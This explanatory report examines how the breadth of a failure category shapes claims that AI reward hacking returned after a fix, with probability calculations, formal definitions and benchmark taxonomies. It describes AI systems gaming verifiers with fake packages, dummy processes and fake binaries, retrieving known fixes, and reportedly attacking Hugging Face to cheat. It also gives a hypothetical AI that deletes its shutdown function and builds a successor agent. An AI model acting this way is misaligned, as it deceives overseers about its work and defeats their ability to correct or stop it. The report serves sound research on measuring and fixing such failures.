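# How broadly to define an AI failure when claiming that it came back after a fix

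## What does it mean to say that an AI failure came back after a fix?

Developers train and test many AI systems against an automatic score. Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, uses the score to change the system, while a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, uses it only to measure the system. In both cases, a program usually decides whether a task counts as done. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the verifier, meaning the test scripts and supporting files that assign reward automatically. A verifier checks for signs of finished work, such as a file with the right contents, and an agent can sometimes produce those signs without doing the work.

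The usual name for this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by a strategy its designers did not intend, though researchers dispute how broadly the term applies. An exploit is one particular way of doing it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on training a language model, explains that developers care mainly because training can reinforce the behaviour, so that scores rise while the model gets no better at the task. Reward hacking can be frequent. In one early training run that *Maco-RL* (2026) describes, agents working on a set of coding tasks retrieved existing copies of the target code in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

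A fix, or patch, is a change meant to stop an observed failure, and developers can make it in several places. The Maco-RL team changed the environment by removing the leaked solutions and protecting the test files from tampering. The MiMo team worked on the model as well, turning observed cases of hacking into training examples. It also had an adversarial agent search for exploits until the agent could find no more, which uncovered many that the team had never seen in training. *SimHack* (2026) describes the general routine as a loop in which researchers spot hacking, intervene to prevent it from recurring, and watch for new hacking.

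Somebody in that loop has to decide whether the next hacking they spot is new or a return of the old hacking. A recurrence claim is the claim that a failure has returned, or will return, after a fix. It depends on a failure category, the description that determines which later events count as the same failure. A category's granularity is how broad or narrow it is.

### One task, three ways to cheat

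*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for generating tasks that an AI agent carries out through a terminal, a computer's text-only command line. Zhong and colleagues use one of these tasks, number 1219, as an illustration. In this task, a server has to run browser tests that take screenshots at three screen sizes. It has no monitor, so the agent must install and configure a virtual display driver so that the system reports all three sizes as available.

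Agents found three independent ways to pass without setting up a display:

- **Fake packages.** The agent builds software packages that carry the required names and contain nothing that works, and the system then lists the software as installed.
- **Fake process.** The agent starts a dummy process that resembles the display server, and plants files that make the startup look successful.
- **Fake binary.** The agent replaces the program that reports screen sizes with a short script that prints the three expected answers.

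The researchers had told the agents to look for shortcuts, so the case shows what the verifier lets through, but not how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

Zhong and colleagues point out that patching any one of these cheats leaves the other two open. If the maintainers add a check that the reporting program is genuine, and the next agent passes by using fake packages, did the failure come back?

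The failure did not come back if it is defined as "this fake binary", because the fix worked and something else went wrong. It did come back if it is defined as "reward hacking", because an agent again collected the score without doing the task. It also came back if it is defined as "faking the evidence that software is installed". That definition names an exploit family, which is a category of middle breadth that groups exploits with a shared mechanism. The table adds the fake process and one hypothetical event, in which an agent reads the expected answers from an unguarded file. Zhong and colleagues report that pattern from other tasks.

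| Failure category | Next agent uses fake packages | Next agent uses a fake process | Next agent reads the answers from a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| This fake binary | No return | No return | No return |
| Faking the evidence that software is installed | Return | Depends on the wording | No return |
| Reward hacking | Return | Return | Return |

The undecided cell is hard to settle. A dummy process fakes evidence that software is *running*. Someone who meant "installed" strictly would leave it out, while someone who meant "installed and working" would count it. They could disagree in this way even if they had the same logs and agreed on every event in them.

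Exploit families also overlap. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,632 successful cheats on terminal tasks into eleven categories and allows each cheat more than one label, giving 6,447 labels in total, or about 1.8 per cheat. Going by the definitions, the fake binary fits both "binary-hijacking", which covers replacing system tools, and "output-spoofing", which covers fabricating the expected output. An agent that later writes the expected text straight into a results file has repeated the output-spoofing but not the binary-hijacking.

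There is also no obvious limit on how narrowly a failure can be defined. Zhong and colleagues use "exploit" more strictly than usual, to mean a single successful instance of cheating. A single instance cannot happen twice, so under a definition that narrow, every fix would count as a success.

### Why people expect failures to return

The best-known argument for expecting a failure to recur comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). The article describes a system that picks whichever option ranks highest by some criterion. Its programmers dislike the option it picks, X, and add a penalty that they think covers everything of that kind. The system may then pick the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X rank highly is probably true of similar options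 too.

The system maximises a utility function U₁, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and chooses outcome X₁. The programmers add a penalty P₁, so that U₂ = U₁ + P₁. For a while, the system chooses acceptable outcomes. Then it becomes more capable and gains more options, and the outcome that maximises U₂ is now X₂, which differs from X₁ by roughly the minimum needed to avoid P₁. The programmers add P₂, and so on.

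Arbital gives the example of a system with the goal of human happiness. It begins with harmless chores, grows more capable, and plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalise a list of known drugs, and it considers researching a drug that is not on the list. They penalise forcible drugging by the AI, so it plans to use an external machine, then to pay humans to do the drugging, then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalise persuasion, it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all seems well until it thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates. Good behaviour straight after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch will hold if the system's capabilities are still growing.

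The prediction has three preconditions:

- The system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a neighbour of X can satisfy the criterion that favoured X.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses a designer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is secretly equivalent to it. With drugs, or with computers, nobody can be certain of that.
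- The designers cannot state exactly what they want. A chess program has an exact definition of a won game, so its programmers do not need an endless series of patches to say which final positions are good. (Arbital adds that a very bad early chess program, forbidden to throw its queen to the right edge of the board, might well start throwing it to the left edge.)

Task 1219 fits these conditions fairly well. The agents were searching for a way to pass, a command line offers many ways to leave the same traces, and the verifier only approximates "a working display". But the task does not confirm the argument, because all three cheats were available before anyone patched anything. Fake packages might turn up after the fix as often as they would have without it. The baseline rate is how often a kind of failure would occur after the fix if blocking one exploit did nothing to encourage the others.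 A rise caused by the blocking is substitution. The nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts substitution, but leftover holes can produce a "return" without it. Experiments with repeated patching provide more direct evidence. In simulated rule systems, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that patches often closed shallow exploits and left the underlying mechanism in place.

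Arbital's argument also doesn't specify how broadly to define a kind of failure. It relies on "most similar" without giving a measure of similarity. Heroin and cocaine are similar by almost any measure, but heroin by injection and an advertising campaign are similar only if we have already decided that the relevant kind is "happiness through drugs".

The same thing happens with a companion term, "patch-resistant". In Arbital's *Patch resistance*, to call a difficulty patch-resistant is to predict that the simple, obvious fixes will mostly fail to remove it and that it will reappear elsewhere. The warning applies only to simple solutions, and Arbital explicitly rejects the stronger reading, which the name suggests, that no patch can solve the problem. Arbital traces most alleged cases to two sources. Either the unwanted behaviour is useful for almost any goal, so the system keeps finding reasons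 for it, or what people want is too complicated for any simple description to capture.

Avoiding shutdown is an example of a behaviour that is useful for almost any goal. Programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it. They penalise deleting or blocking the function, so the AI writes another function to restart itself after each shutdown. They penalise operating after shutdown, so the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is technically off. Each penalty stopped the behaviour it named, but anyone who wants a working off switch would group all three episodes under "avoiding shutdown" and say that one failure kept coming back. That category seems right, but it came from the programmers' purpose, and another observer could describe the same history as a series of successful fixes.

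The two main replies to the argument both dispute its assumption about how the system works. A commenter on Arbital's page, whom the page's author addresses as Paul, agreed with the reasoning but said that nobody sensible will build a system that maximises something explicit minus a list of exceptions, because such a design looks doomed for many reasons. The author answered that the real disagreement was probably over whether advanced systems will end up maximising anything over a rich space, and promised to state that condition on the page. The alignment researcher who writes as turntrout makes a similar argument in an essay about a related obstacle, which is that systems that search for whatever plan a grader rates highest have an incentive to find inputs that fool the grader. Turntrout considers these designs doomed, but attributes the problem to the designs rather than to an intrinsic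 difficulty of alignment.

These replies narrow the prediction, but it still applies to the cases at hand. Reinforcement learning against a verifier is itself a search that favours whatever passes, so Arbital's wording ("some other search") covers it, regardless of how closely the trained model resembles an ideal maximiser.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked instead whether a system could learn more from a patch than the patch literally covers. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, so they forbid blue, then red, and so on. Armstrong suggested giving the robot the whole series of patches and having it infer what they have in common. Some inference is unavoidable anyway, since even "no white vases" has to apply in every room and every light. He hoped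 that a varied enough set of patches, such as "do not vacuum the cat" and "do not use bleach on paintings", might let a system work out prohibitions nobody had written, but worried that it might learn to manipulate the human instead.

One commenter thought the patches were absurdly narrow, since a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase does not conclude that other vases are fine to break. Someone replied that the patches were only illustrations. Another commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn the simpler rule, which here is "no vases". That helps only when the simpler rule is the one people want. A further reply gave the counterexample of a system rewarded when humans press a button, for which the simplest rule may be "get the button pressed". Armstrong later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post. Its example is still useful because it shows that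 a fix, like a failure, can be defined narrowly or broadly. The robot's owners see a recurrence because their patch covered only white vases, while they judged the result on all vases.

A commenter on the same post gave a real case. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and one of its designs let damaged warships swap places with fuel ships in the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow the swap down. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility. If the failure is defined as a legal but unwelcome way of dealing with damaged ships, it came back within a season or so, even though the swap itself was gone. Unlike the spare cheats on task 1219, this loophole came from the fix.

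### Why the answer matters

People draw large conclusions from whether failures stay fixed. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compares alignment to aviation safety. He says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, and that instead "we patch little problems". When an engine fails from metal fatigue, regulators require inspections, and that source of crashes goes away. He thinks AI failures should be fixable in the same way.

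*nicholas decker in hell*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons who beat him for every mistake and every escape attempt. He stops making mistakes and stops trying to escape, but he still wants to leave. The demons infer that beatings will keep working after they have copied him a million times and made the copies stronger than themselves. The post places AIs somewhere between aeroplanes, whose errors are random and uncorrelated, and people, who want something.

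On the aeroplane view, a mended fault should stay mended, while on the other view it should reappear in a new form, because the fix removed a route and left the aim alone. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the theory of agents, makes the idea behind the second view precise by defining an optimizing system as a process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A patch is one such disturbance, so if agents keep getting passes they haven't earned however often the maintainers patch the verifier, that looks like optimization towards the pass.

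But aeroplanes also keep crashing, for other reasons, after inspections put an end to crashes from metal fatigue. If the failure is defined as "a crash", it has come back, yet nobody concludes from this that aircraft are trying to crash. So a failure's return can favour one view over the other only if the category is narrow enough that unrelated faults would not have produced a return anyway.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper also required people to state in advance which observations would refute a theory. "Agents will get round the patch on task 1219" does not meet that requirement, because it doesn't specify which events would count or when to stop waiting. "At least one of the next hundred agents will pass with fake packages or a fake process" meets it, because the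 prediction would be refuted if none of the hundred passed that way.

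## Why do broad categories almost guarantee recurrence and narrow ones almost rule it out?

A prediction can be falsifiable and still be almost certain to come true. "At least one of the next 500 agents will cheat somehow" would be false if all 500 behaved. But if one agent in a hundred cheats in ways unrelated to the fix, the prediction has a 99% chance of coming true, which would make whoever made it seem right about the fix. Elementary probability shows how much of this near-certainty comes from the breadth of the category and how much from asking whether a failure happened instead of how often.

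### The expected number of failures after a fix

Suppose agents commit some failure in category C in a fraction L of their runs. Exploit A belongs to C and accounts for a fraction a of runs. Developers then fix A. If nothing else changes, the failure rate for C drops to L − a. But some agents that would have used A may find another way to pass. If a share s of A's attempts moves to other exploits inside C, the rate goes back up by s·a. Over n later runs, the expected number of failures in C is:

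m = n(L − a + s·a)

The chance of seeing at least one failure follows from m. If each run fails with a small probability r, the chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nr), where e is about 2.718. Since nr is just m, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − e^(−m)

The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for how many rare, independent events occur in a given number of trials. All of this assumes that the runs are independent, the rates stay constant, and the fix stops A completely.

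Broadening the category raises L but doesn't change a, so more failures remain after the fix. The share s also depends on the category, because an agent that switches from A to a similar exploit stays in the category if it covers A's whole family, but not if it contains only A. For that narrowest category, L equals a and s is zero, so m is zero whatever the agents do next.

Observing more runs has the same effect as broadening the category, so any category with a leftover rate above zero will eventually produce a "return". The chance of at least one failure reaches 95% when m, the expected number of failures, is about 3. That takes 250 runs at a leftover rate of 1.2% and 1,500 runs at 0.2%.

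### A worked example with 500 runs

In this example, exploit A is the fake binary on task 1219, and the rates are invented. Agents use A in 4% of runs, its siblings (the other exploits in the same family) in 0.2%, and unrelated exploits in 1%. The maintainers fix A and then watch 500 more runs.

Before the fix, the family's rate was 4.2%, and the rate for the broad category, "reward hacking", was 5.2%. Without substitution, the expected number of events after the fix is 500 × (0.042 − 0.04) = 1 for the family and 500 × (0.052 − 0.04) = 6 for the broad category. If half of A's attempts move to its siblings, that adds 500 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 10 expected events to both categories.

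| Failure category | Expected events, no substitution | Expected events, half of A's attempts move | Chance of at least one, no substitution | Chance of at least one, half move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's family | 1 | 11 | 0.632 | 0.99998 |
| All reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 0.9975 | 0.9999999 |

The fix cut reward hacking from 5.2% of runs to 1.2% without substitution, but only to 3.2% with it. Asking whether reward hacking came back would not reveal this difference, because the answer is almost certainly yes in both cases. Asking whether the fake binary came back would not reveal it either, because the answer is no in both.

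Real agents can move even more of their attempts than this. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers trained a coding model against tests with three known weaknesses until it cheated in about 40% of its attempts. They then continued training copies of the model, each with two of the three weaknesses patched. After sixty more training steps, the copies were exploiting the remaining weakness in 49% to 61% of attempts, which made up 85% to 91% of all their cheating. Without patches, cheating levelled off at about 65% of attempts, so the patches had redirected most of it to the remaining weakness. But the copies were still earning reward for cheating, so the result doesn't give a value of s for a finished model that developers are only testing.

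### How much "it happened again" is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying your odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds you should hold after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

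Here the hypotheses are that half of A's attempts moved to siblings (substitution) and that none did. Observing at least one family event gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99998 / 0.632, or about 1.58, so someone who started at 50% for substitution should move to 61%. Observing at least one case of reward hacking gives a ratio of about 1.0025, which moves the same person only to 50.06%. At the narrowest level, the observation is that the fake binary did not come back. The ratio is then exactly 1, because that observation is certain under both hypotheses.

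Now suppose the observer counts. The Poisson probability of exactly k events when m are expected is e^(−m)·mᵏ/k!. If substitution predicts m₁ events and its absence predicts m₀, the factorials cancel and the likelihood ratio for k events is:

(m₁/m₀)ᵏ · e^(−(m₁ − m₀))

With eleven family events, this is 11¹¹ · e^(−10), or about 13 million. With sixteen events in the broad category, it is (16/6)¹⁶ · e^(−10), or about 300.

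| Failure category | "At least one" | The count that substitution predicts | The count expected without substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A only | 1 | 1 (zero events) | 1 (zero events) |
| A's family | 1.58 in favour | 13 million to 1 in favour (11 events) | 2,000 to 1 against (1 event) |
| All reward hacking | 1.0025 in favour | 300 to 1 in favour (16 events) | 61 to 1 against (6 events) |

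The last column shows that a yes-or-no report can reverse the direction of the evidence by leaving out the number of events. Suppose the maintainers see exactly one family event in 500 runs. "It happened again" is true, and on its own it counts slightly in favour of substitution. But the full record counts against substitution by 2,000 to 1, because about eleven events would be expected if half of A's attempts had moved.

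Breadth is only part of the problem. Counting failures in the broad category still gives good evidence, far better than knowing only whether any occurred. Breadth weakens that evidence because the same ten extra events have to stand out against six ordinary ones instead of one. At the narrowest level, counting doesn't help at all, because any substitution happens outside the category.

The figure of 13 million to 1 compares only two explanations. Anything else that raised the siblings' rate to 2.2% would make the eleven events just as likely, so the count can show that there were too many events but not why.

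### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists about AI tend to gain from a broad category and a yes-or-no question. Rogero (2026) writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "when one avenue for cheating is closed, AI agents often escalate". The supporting cases, from several companies' models, include agents that tried other commands when certain GitHub actions were blocked, and OpenAI models that found a new way to communicate through an internal system days after the company had patched the old one. These cases are better evidence than a bare "it happened again" because they record agents meeting a block and then finding a way round it. They show that agents do substitute one method for another, but they can't show that this happens "often" without a count of the times that developers closed an avenue and the agents gave up.

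A narrower category and a small number of runs make it easier to conclude that a failure is gone. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects and ran each model three times per task. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed every later version of the code, so the models could not find the real fix. Nearly all of them searched for it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, apart from some queries about installed software in a task where such queries were normal. Gui concluded that the reward hacking reported in earlier Claude models had "been resolved".

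That conclusion rests on 60 runs. A model that cheats in 1% of such runs would have a 55% chance of not cheating in any of the 60, and even a model that cheats in 5% would have about a one in 22 chance. The runs do show that Opus 4.8 behaved differently from most of its rivals under the same conditions, but 60 runs can't establish a cheating rate low enough to call the problem "resolved". Gui also counts some exposure to later commits as honest. An agent that lists a project's full history with a routine command may see those commits, possibly including the fix, and Gui treats this as ordinary engineering as long as the agent wasn't looking for them.

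The coding-tool company Cursor reached a very different conclusion about the same model. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successful solutions by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When the Cursor team sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply. These findings don't contradict each other, because Jain measured how often successful answers came from retrieval when retrieval was possible, while Gui measured how often the model searched when there was nothing to find. But a reader who sees only "resolved" and a reader who sees only "63%" will disagree about whether an old failure is still around.

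The same dataset can sometimes support both the claim that a failure came back and the claim that it didn't. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, includes an audit of 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of them the agent took at least one action that looked like an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the verifier. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these bypasses, so none earned a reward. At the same rates, we should expect another 500 runs to include about 69 with exploit-like actions, 51 with submitted bypasses and none with a successful bypass. A report on those runs could accurately say either that agents were still cheating or that the cheating had stopped working, depending on how far an attempt must get before it counts as a failure.

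The audit's count of zero doesn't rule out a low rate of successful bypasses. If bypasses succeeded in 0.2% of runs, the rate of A's siblings in the worked example, 1,300 runs would still produce none about 7% of the time. The audit would also miss any cheating that left no trace in the logs.

When a fix partly works, it is especially easy to describe the failure as either recurring or not. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as files containing precomputed answers. Thaman then hardened the environment by removing those files, moving the grader out of the agents' reach and checking intermediate steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before.

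This is a good fix by ordinary standards. But at a rate of 0.8%, the formula gives four expected exploits in 500 runs and a 98% chance of at least one, so the claim "reward hacking came back after hardening" would almost certainly be true. Recurrence is less certain for a narrower category. Before hardening, obtaining answers from leaked information made up 24% of the exploits. If it kept that share afterwards, the expected number of cases in 500 runs would be about one, and the chance of at least one would be 62%.

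### When the assumptions fail

Runs are often not independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models play Wordle ten times in a row with memory of the earlier games. The answer was hidden in a file the models could find. They often needed several games to discover it, but once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again. Five hundred games played this way amount to only 50 independent trials, and all eleven "family events" could come from two agents that each learned one trick. Counting these events as eleven separate discoveries would badly overstate the evidence.

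Roth and colleagues avoid this by scoring each sequence of games once, according to whether it contains a hack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations go wrong, says that anyone reporting reward hacking should state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. A reader needs all three to know what n and m are.

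Exploit rates also depend on task difficulty. When Thaman made harder versions of the benchmark's tasks without adding new shortcuts, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, a factor of 6.5. If the 500 later runs in the worked example contained harder tasks, and the siblings' rate rose by the same factor, the family would be expected to produce 6.5 events without any substitution. In that example any count of five or more favours substitution, so the maintainers would probably blame the fix for an increase caused by the harder tasks. A comparison before and after a fix therefore has to use tasks of similar difficulty.

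Fixes can be incomplete too. Each of Thaman's four defences cut exploits by between 20% and 42% when used alone, while all four together cut them by 88%. Suppose the maintainers' fix for the fake binary misses one case in twenty. The exact exploit then survives in 0.2% of runs, so 500 runs would produce one recurrence on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The narrowest category can't detect substitution and is useful only for checking whether the patch worked as intended.

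### When nobody knows the baseline rate

The figure of 13 million to 1 also depends on the maintainers knowing that the siblings' baseline rate was exactly 0.2%. They would have to estimate it, perhaps by counting sibling events in the 500 runs before the fix. If they found one, their best estimate would be one event per 500 runs, but the true rate could easily be higher. If it were four per 500, they would still have seen exactly one event about 7% of the time, and eleven events after the fix would be much less surprising.

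Physicists face the same problem when they look for a faint source of radiation. They count particles with the telescope pointing at the source, count again with it pointing at empty sky nearby, and ask whether the difference could be chance. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker recommend a simple test for this "on/off problem" in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*. The test uses only the way the total number of events divides between the two periods. If the fix changed nothing for the siblings, and there were equally many runs before and after, each of the twelve events was as likely to fall before the fix as after it. The probability that at least eleven fell after it is then the same as the probability of at least eleven heads in twelve coin tosses, which is 13/4096, or about 1 in 315. If the maintainers had known that the true expected number of events after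 the fix was one, the probability of at least eleven would have been about 1 in 100 million.

The likelihood ratio shrinks in a similar way. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (2020) describes how to average over the possible values of the unknown background, treating them as equally likely at first and then weighting each by how well it fits the earlier count. The table applies that method to the worked example, keeping the ten extra events that substitution predicts.

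| Failure category | Events in 500 runs before the fix, excluding A | Events in 500 runs after | Ratio with a known baseline | Ratio with an estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's family | 1 | 11 | 13 million to 1 | 74 to 1 |
| All reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 300 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

At 74 to 1, the family count is still far stronger evidence than "it happened again", which provides only 1.58 to 1. But most of the original certainty came from knowing the baseline, and very little of that certainty remains when the baseline is estimated from a single event.

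More runs before the fix would restore much of it. If the maintainers had watched 5,000 earlier runs and found ten sibling events, their estimate of the rate would be the same, but the chance of eleven or more later events would be about 1 in 1.9 million under the test that Cousins and colleagues recommend. If they had counted only exploit A before the fix, they would have no estimate of the siblings' earlier rate. Eleven later events could then mean that agents had moved to the siblings, or that agents had been using them in 2.2% of runs all along.

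## How much does the term "reward hacking" cover?

The worked example gave "all reward hacking" a single rate, as if any two people would count the same events. They often wouldn't. Rogero defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour, and applies the term to cases as different as these:

- OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, so it built a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) to encourage that style. The reward model happened to favour outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on such outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins.
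- Researchers trained a model to spot pneumonia in chest scans. It learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.
- In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other victims. They were apparently trying to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them.

If OpenAI had fixed the goblin habit in June, then by Rogero's definition, reward hacking would have come back in July. Whether that claim makes sense depends on what the cases have in common.

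### Formal definitions

Reward hacking is easier to recognise than to define. Laidlaw (2025) says in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that "you kind of know it when you see it".

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares two measures of a policy, which is a system's rule for choosing actions. J_true(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average by the measure its designers care about, and J_proxy(π) is what it earns by the imperfect measure they actually use. The two measures are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

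J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the owner can patch the proxy by also rewarding the bedroom, because then no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

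But the patch fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average of 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, while the true reward ranks it below. Skalse and colleagues proved that once random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same value.

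So almost any patched proxy is still hackable in this sense, and a prediction that it will be is nearly certain to be correct. The definition only requires that some policy could hack the proxy, even if no system ever does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered that definition too strict. They wanted to exclude proxies that were never reasonable in the first place, and results that are merely mediocre. Their definition therefore relies on a base policy, meaning some ordinary pattern of behaviour that the designers had in mind. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π, optimised for the proxy, does worse than the base policy by the true measure:

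J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal human driving. When the researchers optimised for average speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

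This definition leaves out a lot of what people call reward hacking in language models. An agent might honestly complete as many tasks as the base model did and fake the rest. If the fakes do no further harm, the agent's true reward is no lower than the base model's, so by this definition it has not reward hacked, even if the logs contain many fake packages.

Whether a fix counts as having worked can depend on which of these definitions is used. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its corrected reward function is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The same function would still be hackable under the stricter definition unless it ranked every policy exactly as the true reward does.

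### What evaluators count

People who test finished models use the term more loosely. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading models, uses it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) to mean any way that models "cheat" on tasks. METR notes that the models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, but it treats the cheating as evidence that they learned to cheat for reward in training.

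METR had to make difficult decisions about what to count as reward hacking. On one programming task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but admitted that it might not be cheating. On another task, models often used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and many scored very high. METR left that task out because the models might have forgotten the instruction.

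NIST, the US standards agency, uses a rule that would probably reverse both decisions. When judging whether a test measures what it should, NIST counts solutions that violate the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended or understood. The forbidden operations would count because they produced high scores in a way the evaluators didn't want. The search for nonexistent answers probably wouldn't count because it didn't solve the task.

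The meanings of related terms are also unsettled. DeepMind (2020) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Thaman treats reward hacking as narrower, limited to exploits that target a reward or a measuring mechanism. On *steve2152's Shortform*, a page of running notes, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that the lying and cheating of OpenAI's model o3 was bad, but was confused about why everyone called it reward hacking. Someone replied with the suggestion that "reward hacking" could be used only for behaviour during reinforcement learning, and "specification gaming" for everything else.

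### Misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* attributes these disagreements to people using one name for two phenomena.

Misspecified-reward exploitation happens when a model in reinforcement learning earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. Diagnosing it requires knowing which reward function was used to train the model, as well as how the model behaves.

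Task gaming is cheating on a task in the model's instructions, for example by overwriting the tests. It is a kind of behaviour, so an observer can identify it without knowing anything about the model's training.

Faulty rewards and task gaming often occur together, as when training rewards a coding model for cheating on its tests, but each can occur alone. A language model will learn to flatter if its reward model scores flattery slightly higher, and to overuse the word "genuinely" if its reward model scores that word higher. Neither habit involves cheating on an assigned task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks even though no faulty reward reinforced the cheating, and training can instil task gaming even when every outcome label is correct. The post also speculates that well-designed reinforcement learning may have taught leading models persistence,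 which then carried over into cheating.

The table applies the post's definitions to cases from this report.

| Case | Misspecified-reward exploitation? | Task gaming? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's goblins | Yes | No |
| Fake packages on task 1219 | Unknown without the training history | Yes |
| The attacks on Hugging Face | Probably, since OpenAI had kept training the models while they hacked its internal systems | Yes |
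| The pneumonia model | No, since it involved no reinforcement learning | No |

The pneumonia model fits neither description. One could count it as misspecified-reward exploitation by saying that every training process has an implicit reward, but the post's author considers that unnatural and unhelpfully broad.

The distinction matters for recurrence claims because it affects what a fix could have achieved. Suppose developers close every loophole they know of in a training environment, and the new model still cheats on its users' tasks. The cheating may come from a loophole they missed, in which case the old problem has survived, or from persistence that the model learned on sound tasks, in which case the fix never addressed its cause. If METR is right to assume that cheating on tests shows a history of rewarded cheating, the first explanation is more likely. A commenter quoted alongside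 *Confusion around the term reward hacking* replied that METR's results don't rule out the second.

### How benchmarks divide the category

Benchmarks mostly measure task gaming, and they divide it in different ways. Thaman uses six categories:

- Leakage: taking answers from information that happens to sit near the task, such as the grader's own files.
- Tampering: changing the code or settings that measure the work.
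- Sequence manipulation: skipping required steps, for instance by forging the files they should have produced.
- Proxy gaming: exploiting the way the grader reads an answer, or improving a stand-in such as a self-reported running time.
- Special-casing: fitting the answer to the visible checks without solving the general problem.
- Denial of evaluation: crashing or stalling the grader to avoid a bad mark.

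Sequence manipulation was the most common category, at 31% of exploits. When a run falls into several categories, a fixed order of precedence determines the main one.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. Their classification has three types: hardcoded test cases, modified testing procedures and heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution passes many of the tests without solving the general problem, for instance by computing the answer for small inputs and returning zero for large ones because zero is usually right.

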